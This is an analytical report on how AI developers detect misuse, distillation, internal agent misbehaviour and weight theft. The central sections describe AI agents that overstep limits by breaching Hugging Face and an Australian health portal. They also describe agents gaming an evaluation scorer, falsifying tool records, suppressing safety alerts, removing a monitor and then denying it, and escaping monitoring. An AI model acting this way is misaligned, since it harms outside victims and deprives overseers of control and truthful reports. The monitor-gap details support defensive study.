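The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It gave no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. Detection came too late for some victims, because the group had already taken data and seems to have passed its access on to other teams. The notifications mattered at least as much as the bans, because banning a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder who already has a working password.

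Anthropic's most quoted figure is that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the speed, number and pattern of requests, and estimated the human share at 10 to 20%. Two worked examples in the report give some idea of what this means:

- Finding and exploiting a flaw took Claude one to four hours and the human operator two to ten minutes.
- Stealing the contents of a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to 20 minutes.

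Measured by time alone, the human share in these examples is between about 1% and 14%, mostly below the 10 to 20% implied by Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The report doesn't explain how Anthropic turned activity into a percentage, so the estimate must use some other measure of effort. Anthropic also saw only what happened in Claude. Any hours the operators spent building their software or studying stolen files elsewhere would reduce the AI share. Claude also sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. The estimate is good evidence that a few people supervised a lot of automated work, but it isn't precise.

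Outsiders can check very little of this. The 2025 report names no victims, which is normal, but it also doesn't explain why Anthropic blames the Chinese state or list technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other companies could search for in their own logs. The group relied mainly on common public tools, so there may have been few distinctive traces to publish. Still, Anthropic's September 2026 report includes addresses and domains for several groups, and the 2025 report would have been more convincing if it had included some.

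### What the case counts leave out

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers roughly 40 labelled groups that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes two clusters of accounts, and its October report describes two operations without giving the number of accounts used. The difference doesn't show that Claude attracts far more hostile users than ChatGPT, because Anthropic chose cases that were notable or new and says they are not typical.

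Google's threat intelligence group draws on break-ins investigated by Google's Mandiant business as well as on Gemini accounts. It can therefore find AI use in attacks that didn't involve a Google model, which a developer watching only its own accounts would miss. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in May that criminals had planned to use a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google doubted that Gemini was involved but was confident that the criminals had used some AI model, partly because the attack code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score.

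Reports that something has not yet been observed can quickly become outdated. In September, Google had not observed attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In November, it reported software that compared old and repaired versions of a program, found the flaw and built a working attack without human help, according to am730's *Google威脅情報報告*. The findings are compatible, since building an attack is only one step in carrying it out. But the September statement depended on what Google could observe as well as on what attackers were doing.

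Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them used AI for offensive tools such as malware. This figure counts accounts rather than people, and one person may have dozens of accounts. It also covers only the accounts that Anthropic caught. If malware is easier to recognise than a question about a company's staff, the true share of hostile users who write malware is lower than 67.3%. A rise in banned accounts next year could mean more misuse or better detection.

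The reports establish that certain kinds of misuse happen, and they set a minimum for how often. Their dates can also show how long an operation lasted. The Iranian operation in OpenAI's October report placed nearly 100 articles in real news outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, a period of about 15 months, though OpenAI may have noticed it before reporting it. Developers could make the counts more useful by stating how they learned of each case, because any case that began with an outside tip is one their own detectors had missed or not yet found.

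### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, takes so many answers that the people doing it spread their requests across accounts. None of the answers has to be dangerous, and a classifier that screens for weapons content would not flag millions of programming questions, so investigators look at the volume of requests and the patterns in them.

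Anthropic reported in September that it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese AI developers since February, and it gave totals for five.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
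| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

The number of requests per account matters more for detection than the total. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign had nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each, which is a lot even for a busy programmer. Moonshot was harder to spot. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude and saved at least some of the answers for training. In one ten-day period, it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. That is fewer than six per account per day, so no per-account limit could stop it without also blocking ordinary customers.

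Anthropic tries to trace a whole network to one organisation before acting, instead of banning accounts one at a time, but this approach has limits. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because these developers use the same proxy services. A shared address may therefore identify the proxy service but not its customer. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, so it didn't need suspicious accounts of its own to get them.

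Anthropic competes with all these companies and has published little of the evidence behind its attributions, so its claims about who was responsible deserve more caution than the general pattern. Google has independently reported the same pattern. In February it disclosed a cluster of more than 100,000 prompts, according to TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts*. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* (2026) reports that by September Google had seen an attack with over 100 million prompts, spread across thousands of credentials and fraudulent accounts. Google (2026) also said that the private companies behind such attempts came from all over the world, so a list that names only Chinese developers is probably incomplete.

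These investigations also expose bystanders. The requests that DeepSeek forwarded to Claude included working passwords for a Russian government database, and those from Moonshot included footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. The people who typed those requests thought they were using a Chinese model, but their data went to an American company.

### Identity checks and the next provider

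Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or of access from countries it doesn't serve, such as China, Russia and Iran. It bans accounts that fail. Most customers never see the check, so it is far less intrusive than verifying everyone.

Identity checks burden honest people who happen to look suspicious, such as a traveller on a shared network or a small firm whose staff use one login. A dissident may have good reasons not to send identity documents to a foreign company. Whoever stores the documents also has to protect them. If developers published how many legitimate customers fail the check or give up, outsiders could judge whether the burden is reasonable.

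Identity verification helps less than it first appears to. Someone using a stolen API key appears under its owner's verified identity. One criminal group in Anthropic's report had already collected verified accounts on financial exchanges and marketplaces. In the chikungunya case, the platform's operator regained access within days of the ban and was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

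Checks can still make hostile use slower and more expensive. Help Net Security reported that Google considers the price of advanced models one of the main barriers for attackers, and Google's May report describes groups that register accounts automatically to exploit free trials. Restricting anonymous trials would raise these groups' costs without adding requirements for customers who already pay.

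A determined user can also switch to another model. The chikungunya platform automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Zhipu gave up on copying the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that the company was increasingly finding hostile users who used several models, and its 2026 report of the same title added that such activity is seldom limited to one platform.

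Account linking also works less well when an attacker uses several providers. If the attacker with 50 parts divides them evenly among three companies with equally good detectors, the chance that at least one company sees two flags drops from 26% to about 12%, even if each company links all the accounts on its own service. To restore the 26% chance, the companies would have to tell each other which accounts they suspect.

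## Monitoring the developers' own AI agents

The company that builds a frontier model is usually the first to use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, in which staff train and test a model in isolated environments; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and release to customers. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Some models never reach the last stage, including the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

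Companies use their own agents internally because employees can find faults before customers do and because a capable agent speeds up programming and research. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by thezvi, reports that when OpenAI took one internal model offline in July 2026 to build new safeguards, an employee noted that this slowed the company's own work.

Internal agents are in principle the easiest to monitor, because the developer owns the machines and can log nearly everything an agent does and stop it without upsetting a customer. But testers often switch off a model's filters, so the strongest models can run with the fewest safeguards, where no outsider can see them.

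### What the logs can show

| Signal | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Each command, file change or web request an agent makes | The purpose, since the same command can serve honest work |
| Network traffic | Which machines an agent contacted and how much data moved | Misuse that looks like approved traffic |
| Sequences of actions | A plan that no single step gives away | Plans longer than the history the monitor reads |
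| Written reasoning | What the agent is trying to do, often before it acts | Aims that the model doesn't write down |
| Messages between agents | Shared plans and division of labour | Channels the developer doesn't know about |

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces while it works through a problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one agent in the July attack described the use of a leaked Hugging Face password as "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning. A log of commands would have shown the login but not this assessment.

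This signal lasts only as long as models keep writing down their intentions. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can spot unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and now measures it during training and before deployment. Training can reduce monitorability. If a developer penalises a model for suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to omit that reasoning and still misbehave.

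Researchers from METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the July transcripts at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, write that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. They suspect this is one reason why the agents put a lot of effort into falsifying the record of their actions but apparently none into falsifying their reasoning.

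Some of the falsification worked, and about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained altered tool records. As far as the researchers could see, all of these were small tests. Their search missed some cases, so they expect the true share to be somewhat higher. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI handed over, or if OpenAI didn't count small tests. Either way, a developer needs a second record that agents can't reach. US agencies recommended in October that operators route agents' network access through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. Such a gateway could supply the second record.

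### The Hugging Face attack as a detection case

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 then attacked Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for a way to fool the program that scored them.

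Harmful behaviour was far more common here than among a chatbot's customers. If 1,200 of at most 100,000 agents joined the board, the base rate was at least 1.2%. In the earlier example of a public service, about one alarm in 1,050 was real. At a base rate of 1.2%, about 92% of the same detector's alarms would have been real. False alarms are therefore a weak excuse for missing this attack, though the base rate in everyday internal coding is probably much lower.

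OpenAI had already received warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission during training, but the leaders who handled the later alarms did not know how significant this was. On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and its message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July an internal service failed and another alert followed. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

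Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. That seems fair, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its detectors worked in June and on 5 July, but staff treated the results as problems with a test and a server, although they were also evidence about what the model would do next.

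Hugging Face reacted faster. The agents entered its production systems on 11 July, and it cut off their access on 13 July, according to the company's own dates, given in a blog post by Dubach. It later recovered records of 17,613 actions. It reported the attack to law enforcement, then disclosed it on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that the company knew an autonomous agent was responsible, but not which model powered it.

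OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The agents were still running and, after losing access to Hugging Face, had turned back to OpenAI's internal network. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July a security tool flagged unusual account activity there, and on 20 July investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and that an OpenAI machine appeared in its records of the attack. Once the companies compared evidence, they connected the two investigations in less than a day. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

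The victim had removed the agents six days before an alert led their developer to them. The alert did not stop the damage. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents read 956 stored passwords and keys at 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, including credentials for the sensors of the tool that had raised it. Responders began to stop the runs at 17:37.

### What was missing in July

OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of its internal coding agents but had paid less attention to research workloads. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company's monitors for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that developers do not intend) were not active in the July evaluations.

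OpenAI stresses in its report that its normal product safeguards would have flagged the attack. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to compromise systems outside their task fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial products. This result is useful but a weaker defence than it appears, because a hundredfold reduction would still have left seven of the 700 attackers, and in July one agent's discovery was enough to let others in. OpenAI also had less reason to leave the monitors off than the filters, because a monitor that only alerts staff doesn't disrupt a hacking test the way a filter that blocks hacking does.

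Some evidence was available without any alarm. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and at least some of those tasks are probably impossible. Yet they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that had done more reasoning were also more likely to join in. A developer could, with little effort, identify agents that have worked for a long time on a task no model has solved and watch those most closely.

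When OpenAI later reviewed the training records, it also found that the model's attempts to probe the systems around it and serious cases of unauthorised communication had both become more frequent during one training run. Monitoring these records during training might have revealed the trend before the evaluation began.

In late October OpenAI said that when it replayed the July activity, its new monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared. OpenAI had also tuned its monitoring during the investigation to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in July, so the replay didn't test it on unfamiliar behaviour. In OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet 76 hours before they first extracted data from Hugging Face, which suggests that the 30 minutes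 are counted from a later escape. The replay makes it likely that the new monitors would catch a repeat of the attack, but it's much weaker evidence that they would catch a new kind of attack.

### What OpenAI monitors now

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a four-layer system. The first layer uses activation probes, the same kind of small detector that screens customers' requests, set to be oversensitive. In the second, a model reads an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, the third layer, an investigating agent, reads the whole history and can run code to check what happened. For sensitive workloads, a fourth layer compares the transcript with network logs, which should make a falsified transcript easier to spot, and then decides whether to alert a person.

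OpenAI isn't yet sure that the probes recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also passes on a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag. Suppose it samples each stretch of activity separately. If the probes miss a single harmful stretch, the sample has only a 5% chance of including it. But if the same blind spot recurs in 45 stretches, the chance of sampling at least one is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90

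Sampling is therefore useful for finding what the probes fail to detect, but it is a poor way to stop any particular agent. For the riskiest work, OpenAI sends activity straight to the second layer instead of relying on the probes. This covers its most advanced training runs and its employees' use of Codex, its programming tool, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

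In August, OpenAI set a goal of monitoring written reasoning in every workload that connects a model to tools. By 18 November, it said it monitored all internal deployments that use tools. The October description is more exact about the limits. OpenAI monitors every evaluation and reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success.) It monitors most workloads for other models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. This second group presumably includes GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack.

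A developer also has to know where its models are running, because any figure for monitoring coverage is only as accurate as its list of running models. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July they found another version still in use and shut it down.

OpenAI has published more about its monitoring than it had to, so other developers can learn from these details. But it has not published an error rate for the system, and it describes the resources the monitoring needs only as "significantly more compute".

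### From an alarm to a stopped run

OpenAI's reviewing model checks training runs and Codex sessions at the end of each turn, and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. The company is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

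If each step takes its full allowance, 90 minutes can pass between a harmful act and the pause. On 11 July, the agents began sharing Hugging Face's production passwords with each other 26 minutes after they first extracted its data. A system that met all its targets could still have been too slow to prevent the password sharing, though it would have stopped the two days of intrusion that followed.

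Preventing a harmful action requires checking it before it runs. OpenAI's Auto-Review does this for Codex by having a second model examine any tool call that needs elevated permission. The model can then block the call or ask the user to confirm it. In preliminary tests, Auto-Review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs OpenAI tried. But every check adds delay, and an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each fall within its permissions. Developers therefore also need to review actions afterwards. They can't retrieve data that has already left, but they can find patterns, warn victims and improve the next check.

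Reviewing afterwards is also expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in six days, which would be roughly $300 per transcript if all of it had gone to transcripts. They still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

A September case shows that the human response can be slow even when automated detection is fast. On 20 September, an agent in training that was trying to identify the author of a blog post reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitor flagged this after about 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. That is far longer than the 30 minutes allowed for ruling out a false alarm, although the alert may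 have ranked too low for that limit to apply. OpenAI then found other cases that its monitors had rated as less serious than they were. Some alerts had also been misread because an agent's failure to get the information it sought was taken as a sign that it hadn't reached the outside, when it had.

### How long detection took

| Case in 2026 | Began | OpenAI noticed | Time to detection | Others learned |
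|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July; linked to the attack on 20 July | 8 days to the alert | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI told it on 20 July and the public on 21 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days | Australian government on 10 September; public by late September |
| Outside chatbot reached during training | 20 September | 20 September | About 15 minutes | Public in late September |
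| Agent silences safety alerts | 3 October | 3 October | Under a day | Public on 20 October |
| Agent removes a safety monitor | 6 October | 6 October | Under a day | Public on 20 October |

In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal and opened public and private files. Australian officials said the agent reached no individual's personal data. No alarm detected the intrusion at the time. OpenAI found it while reviewing its models' past activity, then took 30 days to tell the government, which learned of the intrusion 84 days after it happened. OpenAI had told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, so the month's delay is hard to justify, even if OpenAI spent some of it establishing the facts. Australia later made policy recommendations on AI incidents.

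Detection times fell sharply between June and October, probably largely because of the new monitors. But the table can't include cases that nobody has found yet. Monitors tend to catch incidents quickly or not at all, and the ones they miss surface months later in reviews like the one that uncovered the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI has started a review of old activity that it expects to last several months, and it has already notified dozens of outside organisations. Some of those cases will also have long detection times.

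Other developers besides OpenAI have had this problem. According to a July report by Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The earliest of these evaluations dated back to April, at least three months before the disclosure. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to log such cases systematically. Government testers have also had this problem. UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of its 122 runs of one challenge.

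OpenAI described the July attack as an outlier that arose from a rare combination of circumstances. The company is right about the attack's scale, which no other published case comes close to. But the underlying behaviour, in which an agent crosses a boundary to finish a task, looks fairly common.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

The two October cases are worrying despite their short detection times. In the first, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from employees' feedback and told it not to send messages. The agent eventually took this instruction to include safety alerts and suppressed them. The monitor kept recording its findings, but the alerts no longer reached a person, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). In the second, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor while moving some code,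 then denied it when the user asked.

Neither case received OpenAI's highest severity rating, so neither run stopped automatically. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, adds that OpenAI had seen several cases in which an agent launched a new workload with monitoring turned off. OpenAI could still monitor the agent, but not the workload. A company could therefore accurately report that it monitors every employee's agent without monitoring the workloads those agents launch.

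OpenAI responded by instructing Auto-Review to block attempts to disable monitoring. The company also plans to terminate any workload that lacks the monitoring required for its category. Each category would have a safety case, which is a documented argument that the protection is adequate. The termination plan seems stronger than the instruction to Auto-Review because a separate system would enforce the rule regardless of what an agent concluded about its orders. Auto-Review was already supposed to stop agents from getting around security measures.

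OpenAI told reporters that it does not "yet have a satisfying explanation for this behaviour", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. The models may not have understood what the monitors were for and put the assigned work first. Or they may have some tendency to avoid oversight and find reasons for doing so, a possibility OpenAI is now testing. Sol's mistake fits the first explanation quite well. Astra's false denial fits it less well, although models also give wrong accounts of their work for other reasons. Locking the monitors helps in either case, but if the tendency is real, OpenAI should expect agents to weaken oversight in ways it has not yet thought to block.

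### Pausing training

OpenAI's strongest response has been to stop work. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, along with models derived from it. It also delayed its most advanced training runs. Its *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares models for deployment, and says the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. After the September escape, OpenAI again suspended training of its most advanced models. It decided not to resume training the model involved and to start a new run with additional testing. It has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

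These pauses set a company back against its competitors, so they are better evidence of concern than a blog post. They are also voluntary, and OpenAI decides when a problem is serious enough to stop for and when it has done enough to resume. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that the company now considers the number of misbehaviour flags during training when deciding whether to continue a run. If the company published the number of flags that triggers a pause, outsiders could tell whether it had kept to its own rule.

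Pauses also don't solve the whole problem, since the October cases arose in everyday coding work. In July thezvi praised OpenAI for taking its internal model offline but rejected monitoring as a medium- or long-term solution for models that keep trying to get around restrictions. On this view, a developer that fixes each incident separately ends up with a model that misbehaves only in ways nobody has noticed. The incidents since then partly support this criticism, because they kept appearing after each round of fixes. But later incidents also came to light much sooner, and abandoning the September model goes further than blocking the one route it had used.

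## Detecting theft and sabotage of models

A developer can screen requests, ban accounts and watch agents only when it runs the model itself. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other machines without these safeguards. The thief can also retrain the copy to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't recall it. A developer that discovers the theft a month later can warn people, but detection is most useful while the weights are still being transferred out.

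### What an attacker could take or change

A model's weights are the most valuable thing to steal because a thief can run them without knowing how the developer made them. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that unreleased models are the most attractive targets because they tend to be more advanced than anything on sale. A thief could also use a stolen model to train smaller, cheaper ones. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that three US agencies say Chinese companies already do this through distillation. If those companies had the weights, nobody could limit how many questions they asked the model.

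Training methods are harder to guard because they aren't in one file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that they are spread across code, documents, experiments and people's memories, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. It lists 44 ways to attack them.

A model's discoveries may also be worth stealing. In December 2026, US officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break some encryption standards, according to Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

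A saboteur wants to change the model rather than steal it. Corrupted training data or a direct edit to the weights could make a model write insecure code for one customer and behave normally for everyone else.

### RAND's five security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. They defined each level by the strongest attacker it should stop.

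| Level | Attacker it should stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Someone trying out hacking tools found online |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | A criminal who tries many companies and moves on |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders | A ransomware gang, or an engineer with a grudge |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking services | A spy agency for which the developer is one target of many |
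| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A spy agency that makes the developer its main target |

The best public evidence suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic are at about level 3. The Financial Times reported in December that security assessments placed both companies at or just below that level. Its report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not confirm it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, who co-wrote the IAPS playbook and has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither had fully reached level 3. She also wants the government to do more for the companies, so she is not a neutral source.

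Anthropic's statement is stronger evidence because it doesn't make the company look good. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. It also said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level. Outsiders can't check that second claim, and it makes Anthropic seem less far behind its competitors.

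A single level can hide a lot of variation in security within a company. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though probably less and less. A well-guarded data centre does little to protect weights that a thief could also get by stealing a laptop.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Model weights are large, which helps defenders. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. The time needed to copy it out is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

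- At 1 gigabit a second (125 million bytes a second): 10¹² / (1.25 × 10⁸) = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.
- At 1 megabyte a second: 10¹² / 10⁶ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

At the higher speed, a theft could begin after the evening shift leaves and finish before midnight. At the lower speed, it would run through at least one full working week, and an incomplete copy is worth much less than a complete one.

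This calculation assumes that the thief needs every byte and can't shrink the file. Storing each parameter in half a byte, which usually makes a model only a little worse, would cut the slow theft to 5.8 days. The calculation also assumes that the limit applies to all routes out of the building combined. If ten routes each allow 1 megabyte a second, the thief can copy the terabyte in 28 hours. A network limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the model out on a portable drive, and it fails if the thief has taken over an administrator's account that can raise the limit.

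Above all, detection requires someone to monitor the systems. OpenAI took eight days to notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. A thief copying 1 megabyte a second for that long would have 69% of a 1-terabyte model.

A developer also can't put such a low limit on everything it sends out. If each answer from the hypothetical service with 100 million exchanges a day takes up 2,000 bytes, the answers alone come to 200 gigabytes a day, or about 2.3 megabytes a second. The developer would have to apply the strict limit to the machines that hold the weights and let answers leave by a separate route that carries only text. A thief who hid pieces of the model in 1% of that text would need 500 days to get the whole model out.

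In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a security standard meant partly to protect model weights from theft. It included what the company called preliminary limits on outgoing data. Such limits hinder researchers, who often have good reasons to move large files between systems.

### Logs, decoys, vetting and hardware

| Method | What raises the alarm | What it can miss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access logs | An unusual person, machine or time of day | A thief whose job involves the files | In use |
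| Limits on outgoing data | A transfer that is too large or lasts too long | Ideas, photographs and portable drives | In early use |
| Decoy files | Anyone opening a file that nobody needs | A thief who knows which files are real | Established in ordinary network security |
| Staff vetting | Hidden jobs, debts or foreign ties | People recruited after the check | Varies by company; stricter checks are a proposal |
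| Hardware that keeps weights encrypted in use | A machine that can't prove what software it is running | Someone with permission to use the model | On sale in some chips; research for the largest systems |
| Fingerprints of data and weights | Any change since the developer took the fingerprint | Sabotage that came earlier | Established for files; finding hidden behaviour is research |

Researchers load model weights all day, so a log of who opened them has the same base-rate problem as a log of customers' requests. Decoys largely avoid this problem. If a developer creates a file that looks like a new model's weights and gives no one a reason to open it, almost any access is worth investigating. Companies gain nothing by announcing their decoys, so outsiders can hardly tell who uses them.

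Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model, and at that point an intruder who controls the machine may be able to read them. With confidential computing, the chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the machine's administrator can't read. Before releasing the key, the developer's system checks signed proof from the chip of the software it is running. A machine that someone has altered fails this check and gets no key, and the failure alerts the developer to possible tampering. Rosen and Covino want the government to prioritize research on this technology and on tamper-resistant hardware, which suggests that they don't consider confidential computing ready for the largest models.

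Low base rates also limit vetting. Suppose five of a company's 5,000 employees are spies, and a background check flags 60% of spies and 5% of everyone else. It would flag three spies and about 250 innocent people. The company could reasonably use this result to decide whose access to review, but firing people based on it would be unjust, and the company would lose many good engineers.

Nobody has shown publicly how many spies work at AI companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside both companies, but he gave no evidence. His complaint that AI companies vet staff far less than defence contractors do is easier to act on, because it would justify better checks even if he is wrong about the spies.

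### Two insider cases

The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reported that a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents, which described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres but did not include a model's weights.

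In August, the judge threw out all seven espionage convictions from the January verdict, a ruling that many summaries leave out. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he ruled that the evidence could not prove Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

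The indictment dates the first upload to May 2022 and the last of that series to May 2023. Google confronted Ding only in December 2023, after an alert about some further files, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Detection therefore took about 18 months. Google then learned that he had pitched his own company at an investor conference in China. Google's badge records had wrongly shown him at the office while he was away.

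A limit on outgoing data would not have stopped Linwei Ding. The later indictment covered more than 1,000 files, and if each were a megabyte, a limit of 1 megabyte a second would still have let them all out in about 17 minutes. Vetting at hiring would probably have missed him too, because he joined Google in 2019 and the uploads began three years later. A rule that staff must disclose outside work, with occasional checks, would have had a better chance of catching him.

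The OpenAI case is still before the court. A team that searches for surveillance equipment found a recording device in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer on OpenAI's product team, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said it had no sign that he took weights, source code or customer data.

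Officials first described the case as a serious threat to national security, and prosecutors later alleged that the engineer had frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. In November, however, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that a judge then agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The court set the trial for 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

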